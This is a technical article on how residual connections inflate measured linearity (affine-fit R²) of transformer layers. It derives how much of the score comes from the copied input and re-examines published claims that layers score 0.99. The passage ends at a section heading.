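# How residual connections inflate measured linearity of transformer layers

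## What a transformer layer adds, and what it means to call it linear

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it turns each vector into a prediction of the next token. Researchers have tried to measure how linear each layer is, meaning how closely a single matrix multiplication can approximate it. Some scores are close to the maximum of 1. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) reported 0.99.

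Such scores are hard to interpret because, in almost all transformers, a layer computes something from the vector it receives, adds the result to that vector, and passes on the sum. The output therefore contains a copy of the input, and copying is perfectly linear.

### The two additions in a layer

The *residual stream* is the vector that a token carries from layer to layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original embedding, the vector it started with, and the outputs of all previous layers. The paper treats the stream as a communication channel that layers read from and add to, and that does no processing of its own.

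Each layer adds to the stream twice. The attention step comes first and moves information between tokens. Turner (2023), in *An Introduction to Transformers*, writes its core as a weighted average: the result at one position is an average of the vectors at other positions, with larger weights for the more relevant ones. The feed-forward block comes next and treats every token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a fixed curve (the activation function) to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. In most current models, both steps read a normalised version of the stream:

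x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

y = x′ + FeedForward(Norm(x′))

The feed-forward block reads x′, so its input already includes what attention added. Writing g for the two additions together gives

y = x + g(x)

Here g(x) is the *update*, and the path that carries x unchanged to the output is the *skip connection*. The notation hides one thing: because attention reads other tokens, g depends on their vectors as well as on x. (A warning about vocabulary: "residual" in this literature can mean the stream, the update, or the leftover error of a statistical fit.)

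The skip connection came from image recognition. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues found that adding layers to a plain network could make it less accurate. Their 34-layer plain network misclassified 28.54% of validation images, against 27.94% for an 18-layer one. In principle, the deeper network could have matched the shallower one if its extra layers had passed their input through unchanged. The researchers suspected that a stack of nonlinear layers has trouble learning to do this. With a skip connection, the layers only have to push their update to zero, and the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%. They also found that the trained updates were generally small. Turner similarly describes the transformer as a chain of mild nonlinear transformations that compose into a large one.

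The skip connection does not always carry a plain copy of its input. Kaiming He and colleagues first applied an activation function after the addition, so the copy passed through it too. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) then argued for leaving the copy unchanged, so that a signal can pass directly from any block to any other. Transformers went through a similar change. The original design normalised the sum, Norm(x + Sublayer(x)), while the now more common "pre-norm" design normalises only the sublayer's input, x + Sublayer(Norm(x)), as *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) describes.

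In some newer architectures, subtracting a layer's input from its output no longer isolates what attention and the feed-forward block computed, because the model also remixes the part it carries over. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare ten architectures in *DepthBench*, including some that keep several parallel streams and mix them with learned weights, and some that let a layer draw on a weighted combination of all earlier outputs. They report that the frontier models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 are adopting related designs.

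### Notation, and the meaning of "linear"

To score a layer, a researcher runs text through the model and records every token's vector before and after that layer. For n tokens with vectors of length d, this gives two n × d tables, X for the inputs and Y for the outputs, with one row per token. The researcher then centres both tables by subtracting each column's average. The update table is U = Y − X.

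A function f is *linear* if f(u + v) = f(u) + f(v) for all vectors u and v, and if scaling the input scales the output by the same factor. Multiplying by a fixed matrix is linear, and every linear function between vectors can be written this way. For example, f(a, b) = (2a + b, b) sends (1, 0) to (2, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 1), and it sends their sum (1, 1) to (3, 1), which is the sum of the two outputs. An *affine* function is a linear function plus a constant. Adding (5, 0) to every output of f gives a function that is affine but not linear. It sends (1, 0) to (7, 0) and (0, 1) to (6, 1), which sum to (13, 1), but it sends (1, 1) to (8, 1).

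The distinction between linear and affine maps mostly disappears for the scores after centring. If every output equals its input times a matrix plus a constant, the average output equals the average input times the same matrix plus the same constant, so subtracting the averages cancels the constant. An affine fit to the raw vectors is therefore equivalent to a purely linear fit, Y ≈ XA, to the centred ones.

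The size of a table X is its *Frobenius norm*, ‖X‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The *update ratio*, ρ = ‖U‖/‖Y‖, is the size of the update relative to the output.

We can apply these definitions to a toy layer with four tokens, two dimensions, and the update g(a, b) = ((|a| − |b|)/10, 0).

| Token | Input x | Update g(x) | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0) | (1, 0) | (11, 0) |
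| 2 | (−10, 0) | (1, 0) | (−9, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 10) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 10) |
| 4 | (0, −10) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −10) |

All columns already average zero. The norms are ‖X‖ = √400 = 20, ‖U‖ = √4 = 2 and ‖Y‖ = √404 ≈ 20.1, so ρ is about 0.10. No matrix can predict any of this update. Tokens 1 and 2 have opposite inputs, so a matrix must give them opposite outputs, but their updates are identical, as are those of tokens 3 and 4. The best linear prediction of U is therefore zero everywhere. Yet the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, predicts Y with a squared error of only 4 out of 404, so the layer appears 99% linear when only X and Y are compared.

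### Where nonlinearity can enter

Three components of a real layer can make g nonlinear: the softmax in attention, the activation function in the feed-forward block, and normalisation.

The softmax turns the match scores between pairs of tokens into attention weights by exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total, so that the weights sum to one. With the weights held fixed, the rest of attention is linear in the table of all tokens' vectors, and Elhage and colleagues write it as a product of matrices. But the model computes the weights from those same vectors, so changing the input changes both the weights and the vectors being averaged.

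A low linearity score can also reflect attention mixing information between tokens, rather than nonlinearity alone. Suppose an attention head always copies from the previous token. This operation is linear in the whole table, but its output is not a function of the token's own vector. A score that fits Y ≈ XA predicts each row of Y from the same row of X, so it counts what attention brings in from other tokens as error, except where the token's own vector happens to predict it.

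Without an activation function, the two matrices in the feed-forward block would be equivalent to a single matrix. Many recent models use a gated version, W_down(SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x), where SiLU is the activation function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. This version is nonlinear even without SiLU, because the multiplication means that doubling the block's input would quadruple its output. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a small Llama-style model, with 8 layers and about 34 million parameters, trained without the activation function. Its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) stayed near the baseline, which the paper attributes to the gate's multiplication and the normalisation still being active.

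Standard layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Elhage and colleagues point out that every step except the division is affine. The division makes the output insensitive to the input's length, so doubling a vector leaves the result unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that all outputs lie on an ellipsoid.

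In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted the outputs of normalisation layers against their inputs in trained vision, speech and image-generation transformers. The entries of any one token fall on a straight line, but each token has its own slope, and in the deeper normalisation layers the lines together form an S-shaped curve. About 99% of the points lie in the nearly straight middle of the curve. Normalisation squashes the few extreme values, and they argue that no affine map is an adequate substitute for it there.

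The architecture allows a transformer layer to be nonlinear, but how nonlinear a trained layer is on ordinary text has to be measured. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) compared GPT-2 with Pythia-160m, two small language models with the same width, depth and activation function, and found that they differ sharply in which feed-forward blocks an affine map can reproduce.

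### Three claims that share one word

People who call transformers linear may have any of three claims in mind, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

One sense of "linear" is that the residual stream is a sum of contributions. Elhage and colleagues mean this when they write that the stream has "a deeply linear structure". With plain skip connections, this is exactly true because of the wiring, so it holds even for an untrained network with random weights and doesn't need to be measured.

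A much stronger claim is that a layer's output is a linear function of its input, so that a single matrix A gives Y ≈ XA across all tokens. The architecture does not guarantee this, and it may hold approximately for one layer but not for the next. Full-stream scores, which are computed between X and Y, appear to test this claim.

"Linear" can also mean close to linear near one input, which is true of any smooth function over a small enough range. For example, x² is close to a line with slope 6 near x = 3. At 3.1, the line gives 9.6 and the function gives 9.61. Near x = −3, the slope is −6. Similarly, a layer could be close to linear around every token, with a different matrix (its Jacobian) each time, even if no single matrix works for all of them.

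In a short note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, warns against inferring from the stream's additivity that it is linear in a stronger sense. He asks what the stream is supposed to be linear *with respect to*. A late stream vector is a weighted sum of everything the earlier sublayers added, with all the weights equal to 1. Hewitt's test is whether this helps to predict the effect of an intervention. Suppose a researcher adds a vector v to the stream at some middle layer, as steering methods do to change a model's behaviour. If additivity helped, the stream at a later layer would equal its old value plus v, or plus some simple function of v. Neither holds in general, because every sublayer after the intervention receives a changed stream and computes a new contribution, so the terms of the sum change nonlinearly. Hewitt attributes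 this mainly to the feed-forward nonlinearity and normalisation, and to a lesser degree to attention, which draws on other tokens.

His other argument is more damaging. In a network with no skip connections, the output of the latest layer is also a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs, with weight 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest. If that is enough to make a transformer deeply linear, then every neural network is deeply linear, and the phrase doesn't distinguish transformers from other networks. He also dismisses the idea that sublayers "read" linearly, because starting with a matrix multiplication doesn't make a function any more linear.

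This argument seems right, but it shows only that additivity does not make a layer linear with respect to the previous one. It leaves open how nearly linear trained layers are. Hewitt allows that skip connections may make it easier to learn functions on which additive interventions work fairly well, but he wants experimental evidence. Elhage and colleagues were also more careful than their most quotable phrase suggests. They worked mostly with simplified attention-only models, set normalisation aside, and wrote that the activation function prevents the same treatment of feed-forward blocks. The distinction between additivity and linearity is more easily lost in later citations. Razzhigaev and colleagues credit Elhage and colleagues' work with uncovering "a profound linear structure inherent in this architecture", but they measure how well one matrix maps a layer's input to its output, which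 is a different property.

### The question about high scores

A layer that does nothing, with g(x) = 0 for every token, scores as perfectly linear because Y = X and the identity matrix fits without error. Real layers can come close to this case. He and colleagues designed the skip connection to make it easy to reach, and Wang and colleagues note that in deep pre-norm models the updates of later layers can become increasingly weak. A high score alone therefore doesn't show whether the layer's own computation, g, is linear. A layer could score 0.99 with a large, almost linear update, or with a small update that has no linear part, as in the toy layer above.

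Whether a layer is close to linear matters for interpretability, the study of what a network computes, because researchers can inspect a matrix and multiply it with its neighbours in ways that a nonlinear block does not allow. It also matters for compression because a matrix can have far fewer parameters. By Whipp's count, a standard feed-forward block has about eight times as many as the single affine map that might replace it. If a linearity score mostly reflects the residual connection's copy of the input, a researcher could conclude that a layer's computation is simple when it is only small relative to that input, and an engineer could credit a fitted matrix with savings that deleting the layer would also have achieved.

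## How much of an affine-fit R² comes from the copied input

The *affine-fit R²* is the share of the variation in a layer's output that the best single matrix plus a constant can explain. It is the easiest linearity score to analyse, because a few lines of algebra give the exact share of it that comes from the copy. Centring removes the constant, so the full-stream score is

R²(Y) = 1 − min_A ‖Y − XA‖² / ‖Y‖²

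The score is 1 minus a ratio of two squared errors, each summed over all tokens and dimensions. The numerator is the error left by the best d × d matrix A, and the denominator is the error from always predicting the average output. A score of 0 means that no matrix predicts the output better than the average does, and a score of 1 means that some matrix reproduces the output exactly.

Razzhigaev and colleagues use this score but introduce it as a generalisation of Procrustes similarity, which allows only rotations and reflections. They first divide X and Y by their Frobenius norms. Dividing X doesn't affect the score, because the fitted matrix can undo the scaling, and dividing Y turns the squared error into a fraction of ‖Y‖².

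### Both fits leave the same error

Suppose a researcher wants to leave the copy out, and fits a matrix B to the update instead:

R²(U) = 1 − min_B ‖U − XB‖² / ‖U‖²

This looks like a new regression, but it has the same solution as the old one. Take any matrix A and write it as I + B, where I is the identity matrix. Since Y = X + U,

Y − XA = (X + U) − (X + XB) = U − XB

So A misses the output by exactly as much as B misses the update, for every token. Each A has one matching B, and each B has one matching A, so the smallest possible error is also the same in both regressions. Call it E. Then 1 − R²(Y) = E/‖Y‖² and 1 − R²(U) = E/‖U‖². Only the denominators differ, and their ratio is the square of the update ratio ρ = ‖U‖/‖Y‖:

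1 − R²(Y) = ρ² (1 − R²(U))

For example, when ρ = 0.1, the full stream's unexplained share is a hundredth of the update's. This is why the toy layer appeared 99% linear even though no matrix can predict its update.

Anyone who knows ρ can calculate the full-stream score from the update score, or the reverse, so the two scores are not independent evidence about a layer.

### Splitting the output into three parts

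Rearranging the relation splits the variance of the output, which we can set to 1, into three parts:

1 = (1 − ρ²) + ρ²R²(U) + ρ²(1 − R²(U))

The first term comes from the copied input, the second from the linear part of the update, and the third from the part of the update that no matrix explains. If ρ = 0.2 and a matrix explains half of the update, the three terms are 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. The full-stream score is the sum of the first two, 0.98, and it would still be 0.96 if the update had no linear part.

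The copy term, 1 − ρ², is the *identity baseline*, the score from predicting that the output equals the input, with no fitting. The error of that prediction is Y − X, which is U. The identity matrix is a possible solution of the regression, so the fitted score can't be lower than this baseline on the data used for the fit.

Expanding the square gives ‖Y‖² = ‖X‖² + 2⟨X, U⟩ + ‖U‖², where ⟨X, U⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, so the copy term is (‖X‖² + 2⟨X, U⟩)/‖Y‖². This equals the relative size of the input, ‖X‖²/‖Y‖², only when the cross term 2⟨X, U⟩ is zero. If the update tends to point the same way as the input, the cross term is positive, and the copy term includes some variance that the layer added. If the update cancels much of the input, the copy term can be negative.

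How much a full-stream score of 0.99 reveals about the update depends heavily on ρ:

| Update ratio ρ | Identity baseline | Update score if R²(Y) is exactly 0.99 | Update score if R²(Y) is between 0.985 and 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 to 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.63 to 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.94 to 0.98 |

A score of 0.99 is good evidence that the update is close to linear when ρ = 0.5, but no evidence when ρ = 0.1. When ρ is below 0.1, the score is always above 0.99, whatever the layer computes. The last column shows how much information a paper loses by rounding its scores to two decimals.

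### The identity baseline as a forecast of no change

Weather forecasters have a similar problem. Predicting that tomorrow will be like today is often fairly accurate, so high accuracy alone is weak evidence of a forecaster's ability. They therefore calculate a skill score, which *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) defines as the improvement over a reference forecast divided by the improvement that a perfect forecast would achieve. For squared errors, this is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the reference's error.

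If the reference is "no change", which forecasters call *persistence*, the reference error for a transformer layer is ‖U‖², and the skill score is 1 − E/‖U‖². This is the update score. In terms of the full-stream score,

R²(U) = (R²(Y) − (1 − ρ²)) / ρ²

The update score is the fitted matrix's gain over the identity baseline, as a fraction of the largest possible gain. The full-stream score is also a skill score, but its reference is the average output, which corresponds to *climatology* in forecasting.

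Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, writes that forecasters generally agree that the reference should be the most accurate naive method. By that rule, the identity is a better reference than the average whenever ρ is below 1. But Murphy points out that a linear combination of climatology and persistence is more accurate than either alone, and that using it as the reference lowers skill scores.

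For a layer, the equivalent is a *scaled-identity baseline*, Y ≈ cX, with one number c for all tokens and dimensions. (The average doesn't appear because centring has set it to zero.) The best choice is c = ⟨X, Y⟩/‖X‖², which leaves an error of ‖Y‖² − ⟨X, Y⟩²/‖X‖². Dividing by ‖Y‖² and subtracting from 1 gives the baseline's score:

⟨X, Y⟩² / (‖X‖² ‖Y‖²)

This is the squared cosine similarity between X and Y, with each table treated as one long vector. It is never lower than the identity baseline, because c can equal 1.

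The two baselines can differ a lot. A layer that doubles every vector has U = X and ρ = 0.5. Its identity baseline is 0.75 and its update score is 1, but the scaled identity also scores 1 because the layer only rescales the stream. The update score alone can't distinguish this from a linear computation that does more than rescale. A stricter score would measure the gain over the scaled identity: (R²(Y) − cos²)/(1 − cos²), where cos is the cosine similarity between the tables.

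Two of Wheatcroft's objections to skill scores apply here. The first is that a perfect score is often unattainable, because forecasters don't know the exact initial state of the atmosphere. Similarly, a layer's update depends partly on other tokens, so even the best nonlinear function of a token's own vector might not predict it fully. The second is that dividing by the reference error discards useful information, and he compares skill scores with the plain difference between the forecast's score and the reference's. For a layer, that difference is ρ²R²(U), the middle term of the three-way split. If two layers both have an update score of 0.5, the linear part of the update accounts for about 0.1% of the output's variance in a layer with ρ = 0.05 and 12.5% in one with ρ = 0.5. It therefore seems best to report ρ together with the update score.

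### When subtracting the input raises the score

The update score is lower than the full-stream score only when ρ is below 1.

Suppose a layer removes 90% of its input and adds noise, so its update is U = −0.9X + N. Let N be unrelated to X, with ‖X‖² = 1 and ‖N‖² = 0.01. The output is Y = X + U = 0.1X + N, with squared norm 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The best matrix predicts 0.1X but cannot predict N, so the full-stream score is 1 − 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. The update has squared norm 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so its score is 1 − 0.01/0.82 ≈ 0.988.

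Here ρ² is 0.82/0.02 = 41, and the copy term is 1 − 41 = −40. Copying the input unchanged predicts this layer's output very badly, so it is an easy baseline to beat. The scaled identity is a more sensible reference. With c = 0.1 it scores 0.5, the same as the best matrix. The layer's only linear effect is to shrink its input, which the update score of 0.988 makes look more impressive than it is.

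ρ crosses 1 when the update removes half of the input. From the expansion above, ‖Y‖² − ‖U‖² = ‖X‖² + 2⟨X, U⟩. ρ exceeds 1 when this difference is negative, which happens only if ⟨X, U⟩ is below −½‖X‖². The update's norm must therefore be more than half of the input's.

Some erasing does happen in trained models. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the cosine similarity between each layer's update and its input in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They interpret a negative value as erasing features from the stream and a positive one as strengthening them. The value was near zero for the first layer, mostly positive for the next few, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. Around the middle of the network it abruptly turned positive. For the update to score higher than the full stream, the cosine similarity must be negative and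 the update must also be large.

### Where the relation between the scores breaks down

The derivation assumes ordinary least squares, in which A can be any matrix. It fails if the fitting method treats A and A − I differently.

Ridge regression is the most common example. It adds a penalty λ‖A‖² on the size of the fitted matrix, which keeps the fit stable when the inputs hardly vary in some directions. When fitting Y, the penalty pulls A towards zero. When fitting U, it pulls B towards zero and therefore A towards the identity. If a layer does nothing, so that Y = X, ridge regression on the update returns B = 0 and makes no error. On the full output, it multiplies each principal direction of the input by s²/(s² + λ), where s² is the sum of squares of X along that direction. If λ is a tenth of s², the factor is about 0.91 and the fit misses 0.8% of the variance in that direction. If λ equals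 s², it misses 25%. The penalty therefore makes a perfectly linear layer score below 1. Penalising ‖A − I‖² when fitting Y would make the two fits agree again. A limit on the rank of A causes a similar problem, since adding the identity to a low-rank matrix usually gives a full-rank one.

A second problem can arise on held-out data, which is text not used for the fit. If the training inputs vary in all d dimensions, least squares returns A = I + B exactly, so the two predictions have the same errors on new text too. If they don't, perhaps because there are fewer tokens than dimensions, many matrices fit equally well, and standard software picks the smallest. Whether it is fitted to Y or to U, this matrix sends any direction missing from the training data to zero. The two fits still agree on every training token, but when a new token has a component in a missing direction, the fit to Y loses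 that component, while the fit to U keeps it because the input is added back.

The relation can also fail if researchers calculate a separate R² for each of the d columns and then take the mean. It holds within each column, with that column's own ρ, but not necessarily for the means.

The relation also shows why a full-stream score is a poor check for overfitting. Least squares can fit part of any target by chance. If the update were random noise unrelated to the input, its expected R² on the training data would be about d/(n − 1), which is 0.41 for vectors of length 4,096 and 10,000 tokens. With ρ = 0.1, this would raise the full-stream score from 0.990 to only 0.994. On held-out text, the same fit would have a negative update score, because it would predict worse than copying the input. An update score of −0.5 would still give a full-stream score of 0.985.

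### How large updates are in language models

The copied input's share of a measured R² depends on ρ, but papers usually report a slightly different quantity, the norm of each token's update divided by the norm of its input, averaged over tokens. Csordás and colleagues calculated this ratio for Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems. It was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. The identity baseline should therefore be highest in the second half of the network, before the last few layers.

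Updates become small relative to the stream largely because the stream grows. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) note in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that even an update at right angles to the stream makes it longer, and that only updates that consistently oppose the stream would prevent growth. A later layer could compensate by producing larger outputs, but in a pre-norm model its input is normalised, so this requires larger weights, and most training includes weight decay, which penalises large weights.

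An idealised model shows how far growth alone can raise a score. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) model the stream as a sum of equally large, mutually uncorrelated updates. After ℓ layers, the squared norm of the stream is ℓ times that of one update, so ρ² = 1/ℓ. No matrix can predict any of the newest update from the stream, so the update score is 0 at every layer, but the full-stream score is 1 − 1/ℓ, which is 0.90 at layer 10 and 0.97 at layer 32.

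In this model the score doesn't reach 0.99 until layer 100, and many language models have far fewer layers. So when a real model scores 0.99 in its early or middle layers, its updates must be smaller relative to the stream than in this model, or a matrix must be able to partly predict them. Correlation between updates could cause both. If every update pointed the same way, the norm of the stream would grow in proportion to ℓ, and the identity baseline would reach 0.99 at layer 10. Figliolia and Millidge describe roughly this kind of growth early in training. Gahtan and colleagues found that updates from different layers are correlated in all the trained models they evaluated.

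The angle by which a layer rotates a token's vector gives another estimate. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured this angle for each layer of Pythia-410m in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. It was nearly a right angle for the first and last layers, and about 0.45 radians (26 degrees) for most middle layers. The squared cosine of 0.45 radians is 0.81, so a rescaled copy of the input would account for about 81% of a typical token's squared length after a middle layer, but very little after the first or last layer. This estimate is only a rough guide to the scaled-identity baseline, because it allows a different scale for each token and uses uncentred vectors.

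In a comparison of Pythia models of different depths, the average angle in the middle layers shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Halving the angle from 0.45 to 0.225 radians would raise the squared cosine from 0.81 to 0.95. A deeper model could therefore have higher full-stream scores than a shallower one even if its updates were no more linear.

Leaving centring aside, ρ² is an average of the squared per-token ratios ‖u‖²/‖y‖², weighted by each token's squared norm ‖y‖², so a per-token ratio of 0.45 does not mean that ρ is 0.45. Tokens with very long vectors can dominate the average, and many models have such tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gahtan and colleagues found that the norm at the first position of a text peaks at about 310 times the usual size. Because the weight is the squared norm, one such token counts as much as about 96,000 ordinary ones.

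These long vectors also tend to change least. In Pythia-410m, Liu and colleagues found that about 0.4% of tokens hardly rotate in the middle layers, and the ones they checked were the first tokens of documents. Gahtan and colleagues report that the first-position norm in the same model peaks at 42 times the usual size. For a rough estimate of the combined effect, suppose that one token in 250 (0.4%) is 42 times as long as the rest and does not change, while the others rotate by 0.45 radians and keep their length. The ordinary tokens each have an update ratio of about 0.45, and on their own they would give an identity baseline of 0.80. Including the first token lowers ρ to about 0.16 and raises the baseline to 0.975.

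Centring would remove little of this effect, because the long vectors are too rare to shift the average much, but it can change ρ in other ways. For example, if a layer adds the same vector to every token, each token has a non-zero update ratio, but centring reduces the update to zero, so ρ is also zero.

The size of the first-token effect varies widely between model families. Gahtan and colleagues report a peak of about 203 times the usual norm in Mistral-7B, but only 3.4 times in Qwen3.5-9B and 1.5 times in OLMo-2-7B. Full-stream scores could therefore differ between families because of the first token. Excluding that token is a simple precaution. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, drop it from their measurements as a likely artefact.

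Figliolia and Millidge point out that, because of normalisation, two token vectors with the same direction but different lengths receive similar updates. The longer vector therefore changes less relative to its length, and it also carries more weight in ρ. This should tend to make ρ smaller than the typical per-token ratio, even when no single token dominates.

The first layer is often an exception. Song and Zhong fed GPT-2 random sequences of 512 tokens and compared the vectors before and after each layer. The average norm increased 10.92-fold in the first layer, and the cosine similarity between the original embeddings and the output of any layer was close to zero. If every token followed these averages, the update would be about as large as the output (ρ ≈ 1.004), and the identity baseline would be slightly below zero. The input is still part of the sum, but it makes up less than 1% of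 the output's squared length. A high full-stream score at this layer could therefore not come from the copy, and would be evidence that a matrix can approximate what the layer computes.

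## The 0.99 result, and what happened when the input was subtracted

The best-known evidence that transformer layers are almost linear comes from Razzhigaev and colleagues, who measured the linearity of layers in decoders, transformers that generate text one token at a time. They tested 20 open-source models, according to a press release from AIRI, the Russian research institute where most of them work. These included models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families. The linearity scores were close to 1 in every model.

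The paper reports its headline result as a Procrustes similarity of 0.99, but its formula is the affine-fit R². Because an affine fit can use any matrix, its R² can't be lower than the Procrustes similarity of the same two tables.

They then subtracted each layer's input from its output and scored the difference. Linearity fell markedly in their plots, and they wrote that it is "not as straightforward as it is initially estimated". AIRI was less cautious in its press release, saying that information undergoes no nonlinear transformation from layer to layer and that much lighter layers could replace the transformer's complex architecture. The claim about lighter layers rests partly on experiments in which the researchers removed or replaced a few layers.

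### What small updates explain

Razzhigaev and colleagues attribute the high scores partly to small updates, since each block adds a vector with a "remarkably low" norm to the stream. The relation between the two scores supports this. Subtracting the update score from the full-stream score gives

R²(Y) − R²(U) = (1 − ρ²)(1 − R²(U))

Subtracting the input lowers the linearity score markedly only if the updates are small relative to the output and a matrix misses much of what they contain.

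In the abstract, the researchers attribute the fall to the low norm. This is only partly right, because ρ affects the size of the gap but not the level to which the score falls. The update score divides by the update's size, so multiplying every update by ten would leave the score unchanged. A low score means that a matrix predicts the update badly. In later work on feed-forward blocks alone, Whipp found that linear fits left more than 70% of the variance unexplained in GPT-2's most nonlinear blocks.

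The researchers also call near-linearity "exclusive to transformer decoders", although they acknowledge that they mostly studied decoders. The small-update explanation suggests that it is not exclusive to them, because any network with skip connections and small updates will score close to 1. Earlier work by He and colleagues found small updates in image-recognition networks.

They also suggest that seemingly linear blocks can combine into something nonlinear. Exactly linear layers can't do this, because a product of matrices is a matrix, but small nonlinear remainders can add up. In the previous section's idealised model, where updates are equally large and unrelated, the full-stream scores of layers 2 to 32 average 0.90. Yet the stream after layer 1 makes up only 1/32 of the variance after layer 32, so a matrix predicting the later stream from the earlier one would score 0.03.

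### Linearity during training

Razzhigaev and colleagues also tracked the scores through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They used open models with published intermediate checkpoints and small models of their own. The average full-stream score across layers gradually fell in every model. They concluded that pretraining tends to make layers more nonlinear.

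The full-stream score can't establish this, because it also falls when updates grow. Here are some hypothetical changes to a layer that starts with ρ = 0.1 and an update score of 0.5:

| Layer | ρ | Update score | Full-stream score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| Larger updates | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.980 |
| Less linear updates | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.990 |
| Larger and more linear updates | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.984 |

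Doubling the size of the updates lowers the score more than removing all of their linearity does. In the last row, the full-stream score falls even though the update has become more linear.

ρ may change during pretraining. Updates tend to point the same way early on, as Figliolia and Millidge describe, which raises the identity baseline. If updates become more varied as training continues, that alone could lower full-stream scores. Reporting ρ at each checkpoint would show how much of the fall comes from size.

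The evidence from fine-tuning, a shorter second stage of training that adapts a model to a task, is better because the researchers reported changes in the score calculated without the input. They fine-tuned seven models on three reading tasks from the SuperGLUE benchmark and on reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer. The score rose in all 28 combinations of model and task. The smallest gain was 0.004, for GPT-2 on CB, and the largest was 0.382, for OPT-1.3B on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. Gains varied a lot between model families. The three OPT models gained between 0.217 and 0.382 on BoolQ, while no GPT-2 model gained more than 0.092 on any task.

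A uniform change in the size of the updates can't produce these gains, because it cancels out of the update score. So a matrix predicts a larger share of the update after fine-tuning, but it is less clear how the layer changed. It may have started to shrink or strengthen its whole input, a linear but not very interesting change that the scaled-identity baseline would detect. Or its updates may have grown on tokens where a matrix already predicted them well, which would raise the overall score without making any single token's update more predictable.

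The gains also limit how high the scores could have been before fine-tuning. No score can exceed 1, so OPT-1.3B, which gained 0.382, started at 0.618 at most, and OPT-2.7B, which gained 0.356 on the same task, started at 0.644 at most. These limits apply to the reported score, which is presumably an average over layers, so individual layers could have scored higher. A layer with an update score of 0.618 and a full-stream score of 0.99 would have ρ ≈ 0.16, and a lower update score would make ρ smaller.

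The full-stream score fell during pretraining, and the update score rose during fine-tuning. The researchers call it paradoxical that pretraining lowers linearity while fine-tuning raises it, but these are different scores, and one can fall while the other rises, as the last row of the table shows. To find out whether the two stages have opposite effects, they would need to follow the same score through both.

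### A penalty that pulls layers together

In another experiment, Razzhigaev and colleagues trained small models with the Mistral architecture, with 150 million and 650 million parameters, on simple stories and textbook-style text. They added a penalty to the training loss for changing the direction of a token's vector:

λ Σ (1 − cos(x, y))

The sum runs over layers, x and y are a token's vectors before and after a layer, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty should make each layer's output more similar to its input. The researchers found lower linearity scores at every layer, though greater similarity might be expected to make the layers more linear. They describe the outcome as contradictory.

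It matters which score fell, because a large fall in the full-stream score would be hard to explain. If the penalty works, the cosine similarity between inputs and outputs rises, and so should the scaled-identity baseline, which equals the squared cosine between the two tables. A cosine of 0.99 would guarantee a full-stream score of at least 0.98, although this holds only approximately for the penalised models, because the penalty applies to each token's uncentred vector while the baseline uses whole centred tables. However, the researchers specify in their conclusion that the penalty reduced linearity without the residual component, which means the update score fell. This is consistent with the penalty working, since an update can become both smaller and less linear.

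Their tentative explanation is that the model compensates for having more similar layers by amplifying its nonlinear processing. But a lower update score shows only that a larger share of the update is nonlinear. Suppose the penalty reduces ρ from 0.3 to 0.1 and the update score from 0.6 to 0.2. The nonlinear part of the update then falls from 3.6% of the output's variance to 0.8%, so the layer does less nonlinear processing relative to its output.

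Another possible explanation is that linear updates are easier to replace. Suppose a layer adds xB to the stream, where B is a fixed matrix. Apart from the effect of normalisation, the next layer could achieve nearly the same result by building I + B into its input matrices, and the penalty would not apply to this. A matrix can't absorb a nonlinear update in the same way. Training with a penalty on rotating vectors might therefore remove the linear part of the update first. Nobody appears to have tested this.

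The penalised models also performed better. Their average SuperGLUE score rose from 43.33 to 46.06 for the larger model and from 41.10 to 42.78 for the smaller one, and GPT-4 rated their stories higher. The researchers take this as evidence that linearity and performance are linked. But the penalty directly affects the angle of the updates, and probably their size too, so the improvement may have nothing to do with linearity. When the researchers instead penalised the distance between consecutive vectors, the smaller model's average was 41.64 at one strength and 40.64 at a higher one.

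### Scoring individual tokens

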